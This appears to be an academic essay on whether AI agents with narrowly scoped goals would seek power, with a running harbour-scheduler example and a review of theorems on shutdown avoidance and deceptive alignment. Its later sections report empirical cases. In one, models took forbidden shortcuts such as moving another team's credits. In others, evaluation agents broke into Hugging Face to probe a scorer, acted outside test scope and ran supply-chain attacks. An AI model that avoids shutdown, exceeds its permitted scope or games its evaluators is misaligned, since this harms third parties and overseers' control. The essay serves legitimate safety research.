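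The remaining case is a system that is retargetable over its actions but not over final outcomes. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless its first move is to go down the ladder. If changing the parameter only changes which first move the player prefers, most settings favour one of the four other moves, and the player dies. If it instead changes which room the player tries to end up in, the player must survive to get there under most settings, so it goes down the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less dangerous but also less useful, since people usually want to give a system a result to achieve and let it choose the moves.

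## What a majority of possible goals implies about one agent

Suppose a port authority learns that taking over the grid would be optimal for three quarters of the goals its scheduler could have. The scheduler has only one of those goals, so predicting what it will do also requires an assumption about how it came to have that goal. Philosophers dispute that assumption, and they also dispute how much power the agent would seek even if its goal belonged to the majority.

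### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often conflate. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve most of the goals it might have. A stronger claim is that agents with many different goals are likely to pursue power. The strongest, which the case for existential risk needs, is that they are likely to pursue so much power that they would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

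*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) lists five objections to the theorems. One is that they treat agents as clever enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to understand the reasons against doing so. Another is that they assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents. Thorstad's 2026 paper makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' model.

One problem is that the model shows at most that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which gives no reason to think that they want to disempower humanity. The tendency matters if an agent already wants to do so, because people then can't simply switch it off. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would go on to take resources from others. Power in their sense is a good position from which to achieve one's goals, and an agent could seek it for a benign goal such as saving the whales.

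A defender can reply that if an agent keeps running against its operators' wishes, it has already taken a decision away from them. How much more control it needs depends on how hard they try to stop it. If the port authority can cut a cable, call the police or appeal to the government, an agent trying to ensure it stays on has some reason to control all three.

The reply is sound, but the reason to seek more power gets weaker with each step. If locking the server room lowers the chance of shutdown from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, taking control of the government can lower it by at most one more percentage point, and takes far more effort than locking a door. The theorem doesn't determine at which step an agent would stop.

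Thorstad's bank example is less reassuring about a confined agent than about a person. He leaves the bank alone because he values things besides money. An agent with a domain-only reward values nothing outside the harbour, so it gives no weight to harm it does elsewhere. Thorstad calls the general problem *catastrophic underweighting*, in which an agent counts human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. The confined agent leaves the bank alone only if it has no use for the money, or if robbing the bank would harm the harbour more than the money would help it.

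Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* disputes even the weakest claim. Physical resources are useful for many goals, but the worrying conclusion follows only if *extreme* amounts of them would promote almost any goal. Sharadin argues that neither of two standard philosophical accounts of promoting a goal supports this. The difference between useful and extreme amounts is easy to see for a harbour with three berths.

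### Dreamland

In another objection, Thorstad takes the fork from Turner and colleagues' example, with a shutdown state and two pairs of rooms, and replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states called *Dreamland*. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options in either pair of rooms. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for most reward functions compared with going left or right. Dreamland's states can be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

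The reversal appears in a simplified case where the agent must choose one state and stay in it forever. With one shutdown state and two rooms, shutdown is best in a third of the orderings of three different rewards. If eight dream states replace the shutdown state, one of them is best in 80 per cent of the orderings. With 1,000 dream states, the share is 99.8 per cent.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders with a dilemma. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, the threat has a technical fix: offering agents Dreamland instead of shutdown. If they say that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dreams are much alike and value them similarly, they give up the method of counting states that made shutdown look unattractive.

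A defender could try to accept the first option but deny that the fix would work. An agent that prefers dreaming to everything else would leave the harbour on its first day, so the port authority would have to keep Dreamland closed until it wanted the agent to stop working. The dreams would also have to outnumber the agent's other options. Even a 300-bit memory could provide a vast number of dreams, since it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings. But an agent that is still running might be able to use a memory of the same size, and it would then have all those settings as well as everything else it can do.

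The better reply is to accept that agents would value the dreams alike, but to count combinations of features instead of states. Real goals usually depend on features such as money or ships, which vary much more across the states of a working world than across dreams. Under this count, Dreamland has roughly one option and the working world still has many, which restores the majority for staying on. However, the reply relies on a claim about which features goals depend on, and Turner and colleagues' theorem doesn't establish that claim.

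### What a harbour agent makes of the dreams

For a domain-only agent, we know which features those are. Suppose the harbour agent can stay on and permanently set a morning or an evening timetable. If it enters Dreamland instead, it can choose among 1,000 dreams while the staff run the morning timetable. An unrestricted reward function can give each of the 1,002 end states its own value. A dream is then best in 99.8 per cent of the possible orderings of those states.

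The harbour runs the morning timetable in all 1,000 dreams, so a reward that depends only on the timetable gives every dream the same value. An agent that prefers the morning timetable is indifferent between dreaming and staying on, while one that prefers the evening timetable stays on. Adding a million more dreams wouldn't change either agent's choice, but persuading the staff to run the evening timetable would change both.

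The ways of sharing electricity in the earlier grid example are like the dreams, except that they add to the count for expansion. The reason for dismissing the dreams, that the agent doesn't care which one it has, also applies to the ways of sharing electricity if the agent doesn't care which one is used. Counting them separately requires evidence that this agent cares which one is used.

### From rearranged goals to one agent

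Thorstad's remaining objection applies even if we count the right outcomes. He imagines an agent that gives the shutdown state a value of 3, the two left rooms 2 each and the two right rooms 1 each. This agent shuts itself down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one of the right rooms, the new goal favours going right. But the agent acts on the values it has, and Thorstad calls facts about its rearranged values "motivationally inert".

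A natural way to get from a majority of possible goals to a conclusion about one agent is to say that the agent could easily have ended up with a rearranged goal. Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these four values to the four acts, 18 give a crime the highest value. It doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out as he did, or that adding more crimes would make him more likely to commit one.

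We can state the disagreement in numbers. Suppose that for the one goal the designers intend, there are n rearranged goals that favour seizing power, and that training makes the intended goal w times as likely as each of the others. The chance of getting a goal that favours seizing power is then

n / (n + w)

To bring this chance down to 10 per cent, training has to make the intended goal 27 times as likely as each alternative when n = 3, and 9,000 times as likely when n = 1,000. If training fails in this way, the theorems provide a useful measure of how selective training must be.

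Thorstad's example suggests a different pattern, in which the *total* chance of a bad goal depends only on how well the agent learns. If that total is 10 per cent, it stays at 10 per cent whether there are three possible bad goals or 1,000.

Which pattern is more accurate depends on the source of the error. An operator who accidentally shuffles a table of rewards produces something like the first pattern. So does training only in the harbour, which can't distinguish a harbour goal from several wider ones. An agent that learns from many varied examples why robbery is wrong fits the second pattern better, because the same reasons count against crimes that were not among the examples.

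Thorstad supports his claim that learning can do this partly by arguing that language models already make good moral judgements. He asked GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer quickly. It refused and gave the right reasons. This is decent evidence about what the model understands, but weak evidence about what an agent would do when it had the opportunity and something to gain.

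A defender might add that nobody needs a majority to worry. Tarsney rightly remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough, and a much smaller chance would be enough too. But this also makes the theorems less important, because their majorities don't set a lower bound on that probability.

### Desires drawn at random

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), grants the assumption that Thorstad disputes and works out what follows. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires we know nothing about. Her desires assign a number to each *world*, a complete way that things could turn out. We draw these numbers at random, subject to three conditions. Every world has the same expected value, each world's value is as likely to fall a given distance above that expected value as below it, and the values of different worlds are independent.

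In Gallow's main results, a world includes what Sia chose, so she can care about how an outcome came about. If she has to choose once between two acts, such as seizing the grid and leaving it alone, these assumptions make her equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts do. With n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is 25 per cent for three acts. Gallow finds three biases within these limits.

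The first is towards acts that *leave less to chance*. If an act gives the possible worlds the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, Gallow measures how little it leaves to chance by

√(p₁² + p₂² + …)

The score is 1 for a certain result and about 0.71 for a coin toss. If the values of worlds follow the same normal distribution, acts with a higher score are more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst, because averaging over several worlds makes extreme values rarer. The effect is modest. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses them with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent. By the same method, an act with a certain result, compared with two coin tosses, is best about 37 per cent of the time, and each coin toss is best about 32 per cent of the time.

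Confining the goal can make this bias much stronger, and power-seeking therefore more predictable, provided that outside control helps the agent achieve the goal. In the earlier reliability example, the harbour agent gets its preferred timetable with probability 0.95 by permitted means and 0.99 with outside control. If every combination of plan and result has its own random value, as in Gallow's model, the agent's best plan involves outside control only about 50.7 per cent of the time, because the agent may also care strongly about who runs the grid. If the agent cares only about the timetable, and outside control has no drawbacks, then outside control is better for every agent that prefers one timetable to the other.

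Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will certainly make her choose a. There are three possible outcomes, and keeping her desires lets her choose the better of two of them. If the values of the three outcomes are independent and follow the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times out of three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has, because it no longer has the abandoned goal. That may show that the agent isn't irrational after the change, but it less clearly undermines Gallow's calculation, in which Sia ranks the possible futures by the desires she has before the change.

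The last bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. In one game, Sia can each day take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes whose values follow the same distribution, the first is the best only a tenth of the time, so she usually waits. This is not a bias towards survival, because an act can allow more choices without guaranteeing them. Gallow describes a version in which Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing roulette allows more later choices, so, other things equal, a random Sia is more likely to play.

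An agent whose goals concern only a harbour has no reason to wait for later choices unless they also differ in their effects on the harbour. Ten more decisions about the next town's electricity would not give it a reason.

Gallow concludes that the biases support a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best. He also warns that an outcome can be more likely than each alternative and still be unlikely. For example, someone asked for a number up to a billion is more likely to choose 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably choose neither.

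### Single plans and first actions

Gallow's result about even odds compares one act with another. For an agent that makes many decisions, Gallow first considers a *resolute* agent, which chooses a complete plan at the start and keeps to it, so each plan counts as one act. In a forum exchange about a draft of the paper, Jeremy Gillen objected that this compares the wrong things. Part of the exchange appears in *All of J. Dmitri Gallow's Comments + Replies*.

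Suppose an agent has ten plans to choose from, and the outcome of each is certain. Eight begin with taking over the grid and two with leaving it alone. Any one takeover plan is as likely to be better than either plan that leaves the grid alone as it is to be worse. But the best of the ten begins with a takeover 80 per cent of the time, and that is the figure needed to predict the agent's first action.

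Gallow's own bias towards later choices already covers this case, because more plans begin with a takeover. But Gallow said that two biases conflict when an agent considers plans that seek power. If an early action leaves more choices for later, more plans begin with it, which favours the action, but those plans may also leave more to chance, which counts against it. He had no idea which bias would be stronger. He also said he wanted to prove things about every decision problem, not about one model.

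Gillen proposed an example where neither bias applies, because the environment is deterministic and the number of available actions stays the same. An agent can make a million small changes to the world, each moving some quantity by 0.01, or it can first improve its technology and then make 999,999 changes of 0.1. With the improvement, it can move a single quantity by a total of almost 100,000, rather than 10,000. Gillen thought that nearly all the best plans could begin with the improvement, even though the agent was equally likely to prefer either of any two particular plans.

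I think Gillen is right about what we need to predict, but his example depends on similar worlds having similar values, as well as on the choice between plans and first actions. Gallow's independence condition rules out that similarity. In the earlier crane example, the harbour loads 730 ships in a year without the repair and 1,092 with it. If every total has its own independent random value, an agent is as likely to prefer 730 as 1,092, whereas an agent whose reward rises with the number of ships always repairs the crane. People usually give schedulers goals with this sort of structure, so Gallow's even odds don't apply to them.

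### Positions that power can't rank

Tarsney makes weaker assumptions than Gallow. He represents an agent's situation as a branching diagram of choices and chance events, in which each path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A *lottery* is a list of probabilities for those outcomes. Each position in the diagram makes a set of lotteries available to the agent, and roughly, the larger that set is, the more power the agent has.

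Tarsney's *random agent* maximises expected utility and breaks ties at random. Its utilities lie between 0 and 1, and their distribution satisfies three conditions. First, swapping the utilities of outcomes never changes how likely an assignment of utilities is. Second, every set of assignments with positive volume has a positive probability. Third, the agent almost certainly isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Tarsney doesn't assume that utilities are independent. A claim counts as convergence only if it holds for *every* such distribution.

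He then proves how often such an agent chooses the more powerful of two positions, on four definitions of "more powerful":

| The more powerful position offers | A random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other offers, and more | More often than not |
| Those lotteries, with room to shift a little probability between any two outcomes | With probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of the other's lotteries, and more | At least as often as not |
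| A relabelled copy, with the same room to shift probability | More often than not |

The third row is the weakest because the additional lotteries may be useless. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, while going down offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping the labels of outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so going down gives more power. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and the two preferences are equally likely.

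A domain-only agent can also be an exception to the first row. If taking over the grid adds only new ways of sharing electricity, a random agent is more likely than not to do it, but an agent that cares only about the timetable is indifferent. This is consistent with the first row because domain-only goals occupy zero volume in the space of all goals about the region. The second row applies to the harbour agent unless it is indifferent between all harbour conditions. An agent that can shift probability between *any* two outcomes can shift it from a worse timetable to a better one.

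These definitions leave many pairs of positions unranked, and Tarsney proves that no definition can rank them all and still predict what random agents choose. His proof works for three or more outcomes, and we can illustrate it with four timetables. Office A lets the agent rule out one timetable, then picks each of the other three with probability 1/3. Office B lets the agent favour one timetable, then picks that one with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/6.

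| The agent's goal | Office A | Office B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three timetables are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One timetable is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers Office A because it wants the power to prevent the one bad result, while an agent that is hard to please prefers Office B. Both kinds of goal are symmetric across the four timetables, since any of them could be the exception. Office A is therefore the more likely choice if the distribution concentrates on agents that are easy to please, and Office B is more likely if it concentrates on agents that are hard to please. Whichever office is said to give more power, most agents choose the other under some permitted distribution.

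In this example, Office A is better exactly when the two middle utilities add up to more than the highest and lowest do. If the utilities are independent and uniform, this happens half the time, so we have to know something about the goal to predict the choice. We often know something about a harbour agent's goal, so the impossibility result is less of an obstacle than it is for an agent whose goals are unknown.

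### Near-absolute power for someone who wants one harbour

Power is a better guide to an agent's choices the closer the agent gets to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any goal, because an agent with absolute power can always choose its favourite outcome. Absolute power is probably unattainable, but near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the lotteries available to an agent only slightly change the highest expected utility it can achieve. Tarsney expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless their prospects without it are already very good or the drawbacks of seeking it are too great.

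A confined goal makes the first exception much more likely to apply. Suppose one agent values only one of 1,000 equally likely arrangements of the whole region. It has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting that arrangement if it does nothing, and a successful bid for power would raise this to 99.9 per cent. If failure is worth nothing, it should try even when its bid has a 99.8 per cent chance of failing. The harbour agent wants a particular timetable and has a 95 per cent chance of getting it if it does nothing. If a successful bid would also raise its chance to 99.9 per cent and failure is again worth nothing, it should try only if the chance of failure is below about 4.9 per cent.

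The port authority in this example has already given its harbour agent near-absolute power over everything the agent cares about, and did so on purpose. An agent with reliable, permitted ways to reach its goals has less reason to gamble, so a port authority has some reason to give its scheduler effective control of the harbour, although people may have good reasons to keep some decisions for themselves.

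How much an agent must control outside the harbour to secure it fully depends on what can disturb the harbour. A backup generator might raise the reliability of the agent's control from 0.95 to 0.99. Going from 0.99 to 0.999999 might require control of the upstream dam, the shipping companies and the ministry that can close the port. For each decision, this further gain is worth less than 0.01 of the difference between success and failure, so the extra control is worth seeking only if the agent can get it very easily or keep it for a very long time.

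One agent's power of this kind also need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney describes a group of friends ordering a pizza who all like the same toppings but would defer to any other suggestion, so each has absolute power over the order. He expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't defer. But two schedulers who want completely different things can each have nearly complete control of their own harbour, as long as neither needs the other's pilots.

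## Whether trained AI systems keep their goals and actions within scope

A scheduler that already controls its harbour has little reason to take risks to gain more control, provided its goal concerns only that harbour. The port authority can't set the goal directly. It chooses the rewards in training, and the trained agent's goal, if it has one, may be broader than those rewards. Whether the goal stays within the harbour is partly a theoretical question, because many different goals fit the same training. Since 2025 there has also been evidence from AI models, though most of it concerns their behaviour rather than their goals.

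### Goals that fit the same training

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask how much of the counting argument still holds after training has ruled out most goals. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function, and that this function may differ from the one its designers trained it with. A reward function belongs to the *training-compatible goal set* if, in each state the agent visited during training, the action the trained agent takes there has the highest expected reward under that function.

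In the video game CoinRun, an agent gets a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so the agent's behaviour was consistent with both "reach the coin" and "reach the end". When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation despite correct feedback throughout training.

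A harbour agent can have the same ambiguity about the scope of its goal. Let d again be the condition of the harbour and o the outside state, and compare two goals:

R₁(d, o) = r(d)

R₂(d, o) = r(d) + w(o)

R₁ is domain-only, while R₂ adds some value w for the state of the region. If the authority trains the agent in a simulator where the region never changes, w(o) is the same number in every state, so the same actions are always best under both goals. This remains true if the region changes independently of the agent. A blackout that happens whatever the agent does adds the same amount to the value of every option, so it doesn't change which option is best. More training of this kind improves the agent's scheduling but provides no information about w.

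The authority can learn about w only by giving the agent chances to affect the region. Suppose the wider goal gives 1 point for each ship loaded at home and v points for each ship loaded at the next port. In training, the agent can sometimes give up one of its own ships so that the next port can load two more, and it learns to refuse, so v is at most 1/2. If it also refused to trade one ship for 50, the limit would fall to 1/50. But an agent with v = 0.01 would refuse both trades and still give up one ship so that the next port could load 101 more.

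If an agent had chances to help the next port without affecting its own domain, its choices would reveal even a tiny v. However, a training reward based only on the domain is the same whether or not the agent takes such a chance, so it doesn't teach the agent to leave the next port alone. An authority that wants to train an agent to ignore the region may therefore need a training reward that depends on the region or on the agent's own actions, such as one that includes a penalty for meddling.

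### Shutdown in a new situation

Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns an agent that reaches a state unlike any it met in training, where one of its available actions shuts it down. They assume that no reward is negative and that the agent collects the reward for the shutdown state only once. If the agent keeps running, it can reach *recurrent* states, which it can revisit repeatedly.

Suppose the learned goal gives a reward of 10 for shutting down and 0.5 for each step in a recurrent state, where the agent could stay from the next step onwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, staying there is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 0.5 and staying is worth 10 × 10 = 100, so the agent keeps running. The agent saw neither state in training, so both goals fit its training equally well.

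With n suitable recurrent states, each goal that favours shutdown has n swapped versions that favour running, and no two swaps produce the same goal. This meets the conditions of Turner and Tadepalli's retargetability theorem, so at least n/(n + 1) of the training-compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown. That is at least 75 per cent for three recurrent states and 99 per cent for 99.

A recurrent state counts only if the agent is patient enough for repeated visits to outweigh a single one. If the agent can stay in the state after reaching it, the state has to be within 22 steps at a discount factor of 0.9, and within 459 steps at 0.99. More states therefore count when the agent is more patient, which raises the guaranteed share.

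Some of the tendency arises because the model gives the shutdown reward only once. With one recurrent state one step away, a discount factor of 0.9, and independent uniform rewards, shutdown is best for only 5 per cent of goals. It would be best for half of them if the shutdown state gave its reward at every step, as a terminal state does in Turner and colleagues' model. The tendency also depends on the ban on negative rewards. If shutdown has a reward of −2 and the only other reachable state gives −1 at every step, shutdown is best. It is still best after the two rewards are swapped, because the other state then gives −2 at every step.

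The theorem also requires that the agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it visited in training. It therefore doesn't cover a harbour agent that finds a working connection to the grid's controls, because that agent can still go back to assigning berths as it did in training.

Krakovna and Kramar list these assumptions themselves and ask for work that relaxes them. Their most doubtful assumption for a confined agent is that training picks at random from the compatible goals. The swap treats the reward of each unfamiliar state as free to take any value, but a learned goal probably extends to new states through features they share with familiar ones. If the agent values full berths, that already determines how much it values them during a blackout, even if it has never met a blackout. Swapping that reward with the one for shutdown gives a goal that fits the training but seems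 unlikely to come from any ordinary learning process. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that there is an incentive to weaken human control, but also comments that the theorem moves the idealisation "from optimality to training-compatibility rather than discharging it". The outcome for the harbour depends on how the agent's goal extends beyond its training, and counting all the possible extensions can't determine that.

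### The case for broadly scoped goals

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) expect advanced systems to develop *broadly scoped* goals, by which they mean goals that apply to long periods, large scales, many kinds of task or unprecedented situations. They think such goals will mostly arise when a system generalises beyond the tasks its developers fine-tuned it on.

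Ngo and colleagues' main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English. It also followed instructions in French, which suggests it had learned something about obedience that didn't depend on the language. They add that learning may favour simple goals, and that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English" or "follow instructions up to a particular time step". Developers may also train systems directly on long, open-ended work, such as running a large organisation.

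The argument from simplicity works for some wider goals but not others. "Load ships" is simpler than "load ships in this harbour", so an agent might well learn to care about ships anywhere. But simplicity counts against "load ships in this harbour and keep the town's lights on", because it is longer than the harbour goal alone. The InstructGPT example is also reassuring in one way. A system that has learned to follow instructions in general should follow an instruction to stay in the harbour, so a goal that covers many situations needn't give the agent any reason to control more of the world.

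Breadth in time is more troubling because training may protect it. Ngo and colleagues compare two policies with the same unintended goal. One plans only for the immediate future, so it acts on the goal during training, earns less reward, and training changes it. The other plans far ahead and recognises that it is in training, so it takes the rewarded action every time to keep its goal intact until it can act on it after training. Ngo and colleagues call this *deceptive alignment*. If the harbour agent behaved this way, the trades with the next port would not reveal its goal, because an agent that wanted more ships everywhere would refuse each trade for as long as it believed the authority was watching.

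Ngo and colleagues present much of this as conjecture. They leave open to what extent existing networks have internal goals, and claim only that goal-directed planning will become more common.

### What reward does to an agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner disputes the assumption that a reward function describes a trained agent's goals. He argues that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning won't come to value their reward signal primarily and for its own sake. He also thinks it is usually wrong to treat reward as a measure of how good each state is. In many set-ups, he writes, reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, rewarding a cleaning robot for picking up rubbish strengthens whatever computations led it to recognise rubbish, approach it and put it away.

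Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, expected a capable enough learner to work out which physical event produces its reward and to take control of that event. Like Turner, Ngo and colleagues distinguish the learned goal from the training reward, but they count "maximise the number the supervisor records" among the goals that training might produce, because such a goal would earn high reward on every task. Depending on which view is right, the harbour agent's real domain could be the berths or the clerk's office.

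If Turner is right, rewarding an agent only for results in one domain does not guarantee that its goal will be confined to that domain. Rewarding a harbour agent for full berths strengthens whatever the agent was computing when it filled them, which could be a plan for this harbour, a general habit of finishing tasks, or a habit of getting around obstacles. A general model also already has habits from earlier training.

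Turner has since applied this criticism to his own theorems. He now calls it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals, and has written that a critic was right to call thinking about optimal policies misguided. He still finds the theorems interesting as statements about the goals inside an agent that plans, and he thinks the retargetability results are more likely to apply to real training. His change of view doesn't undo Krakovna and Kramar's argument, which already concerns learned goals, but it makes the argument depend more on their assumption that the agent learns a goal.

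### Three reasons an agent might leave its scope

Suppose a trained agent does something outside its domain. It may have a wider goal and value the outside result for itself. It may have a narrow goal and use outside means to achieve it, which would be compatible with a perfectly domain-only goal. Or it may have misread the limit and believed that the action was allowed. A single act looks the same in all three cases, but the explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the situation changes:

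| Change in the situation | Wider goal | Narrow goal, outside means | Misread limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outside action no longer helps the task | Continues | Stops | Stops |
| Permitted means are enough for the task | Continues | Mostly stops | Mostly stops |
| The limit becomes unmistakable | Continues | Continues | Stops |

The predictions are rough. For example, an agent with a wider goal might also respect clear limits, and an agent can have more than one of these reasons at once. The predictions still show what a useful experiment has to vary.

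### Shortcuts in ordinary office tasks

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports an experiment that varied most of these factors. Ten language models were given seven tasks of the kind a remote assistant might do at a computer terminal. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as covering a budget shortfall with another team's credits without the finance department's approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model did every version three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. A program checked the final state of the files and services, so the main scores did not depend on the reasons the models gave.

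The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. The circumstances made a large difference:

| Version of the task | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---:|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
| Rules about the shortcut are vague | 14 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure can't succeed | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

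(Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report some of these as differences in percentage points, which convert to the whole numbers shown.) Telling the models that success was critical had no effect on the rate, and adding a threat to something's continued existence had almost none.

The last two rows of the table are evidence against a wider goal. If the models had valued the other team's credits for their own sake, they should have kept taking them when the credits no longer helped. The number fell from 17 to 1, as expected from the causal test for control incentives. But the drop rules out only a desire for what these shortcuts provided, since a model that cared about something absent from all seven tasks would not have shown it.

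Models probably misread the limits in some of the cases, since vague rules led to more shortcuts than clear ones, but misreading is unlikely to explain most of the cases in which the rules were clear. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the records and confirmed that in 83 of the 86 cases the model had taken a shortcut towards completing the task. In 74 of the 83, the model had tried the official procedure first, and in 69 it had opened the relevant policy or another document that set out the limit. They acknowledge that opening a document doesn't prove that the model understood it.

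The models were probably trying to finish a narrow task and turning to unpermitted means when the permitted ones failed. In one run, GLM-5.1 covered a shortfall by moving 500 credits from another team and noted that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortfall, reported it and left the task unfinished. If a port authority's budget office refused to fund a second tug crew, the authority would want its scheduler to do what GPT-5.5 did.

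GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs each, even when the official procedure couldn't succeed. This is the clearest evidence here of models staying within scope, but each model's true shortcut rate could still be as high as about 2 per cent, which could matter for a scheduler that makes thousands of decisions. Two Gemini models took shortcuts in about 17 per cent of their runs and accounted for two thirds of all cases.

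In a small follow-up, the Gemini models' behavior depended heavily on the set-up. On the three tasks with the most shortcuts, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18. Leaving the rule unchanged but giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck produced the same reduction.

The tasks were short and had no real users or lasting consequences. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts contained a clear mention that the situation might be a test, but a model could suspect this without writing it down.

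### What models write about power

Other tests score what a model writes in reply to a scenario. InstrumentalEval has 76 scenarios on themes such as evading shutdown, copying itself and deceiving people. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) adds a short passage to the end of each scenario. One version encourages the model to protect its ability to finish the task, and another tells it to be transparent and accept being overridden. The paper measures the difference in the rate of instrumental answers between the two versions. A large difference would mean that the benchmark measures how the model responds to instructions at least as much as it measures a settled tendency.

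Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, used the same scenarios to follow one model through its training. The model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, first learned from example answers, then from comparisons between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. If reinforcement learning on narrow tasks steadily produced an interest in power, the rate of instrumental answers should have kept rising during the last stage:

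| Stage of training | Instrumental answers |
|---|---:|
| After learning from examples | 25.0% |
| After learning from comparisons | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose early and then fell below where it had started. It also fell in preliminary results for a larger model in the same family, from 35.5 per cent after learning from examples to 22.4 per cent at the end. A quarter of the smaller model's answers were already instrumental before any reinforcement learning, so it can't have caused those answers. The model may have picked up such reasoning from human-written text.

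The exact rates are uncertain because another language model decided which answers counted as instrumental, and a second judge agreed with it on about 69 per cent of answers on average and only 55 per cent at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also stress that an instrumental answer doesn't establish an internal goal. An agent's actions with a real budget or network are better evidence of whether it stays within scope than its written answers about imaginary ones.

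### Agents that left their evaluations

According to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in December 2025 that none of the models it had tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. This had changed by summer 2026.

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents came from one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations, and published a technical report in August. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an independent investigation the same month. It found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack, and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked.

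That motive could fit either a wider goal or a narrow one. An agent that wanted a high score for itself would have a goal about the scorer, which is outside the task. An agent that only wanted to complete the task might study the scorer to learn what counts as completion. The breach is strong evidence that agents can act far outside the environment their developers intended, but it doesn't show which of these goals they had.

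AISI had its own incident during a cybersecurity challenge. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* dates the challenge to 28 July. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI reviewed all 122 runs and found that the overwhelming majority went as intended. In 10 runs, agents acted outside the limits of the test in 19 separate ways, and some of these actions affected real people and organisations.

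In this case, the agents may well have misread a limit. AISI had deliberately given them internet access, so they had not escaped from anything, as the programmer Simon Willison points out. The instructions named some systems as out of scope, but according to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. AISI thinks this may have contributed to what happened.

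Unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the models responded to them differently. Anthropic's Mythos 5 left the scope in 9 of 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, and no other model did. GPT-5.6 Sol's out-of-scope actions were attempts to find a way into the simulated network, as one would expect from a system pursuing a narrow goal by means outside its scope. AISI seems to suspect more than a misunderstanding by Mythos 5, since its October inquiry into the incident is titled *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*.

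### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then used a simulation, in which no agent could reach a live system, to test whether GPT-6 Astra would attack software outside the scope of a security exercise. AISI ran the test before OpenAI released the model, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

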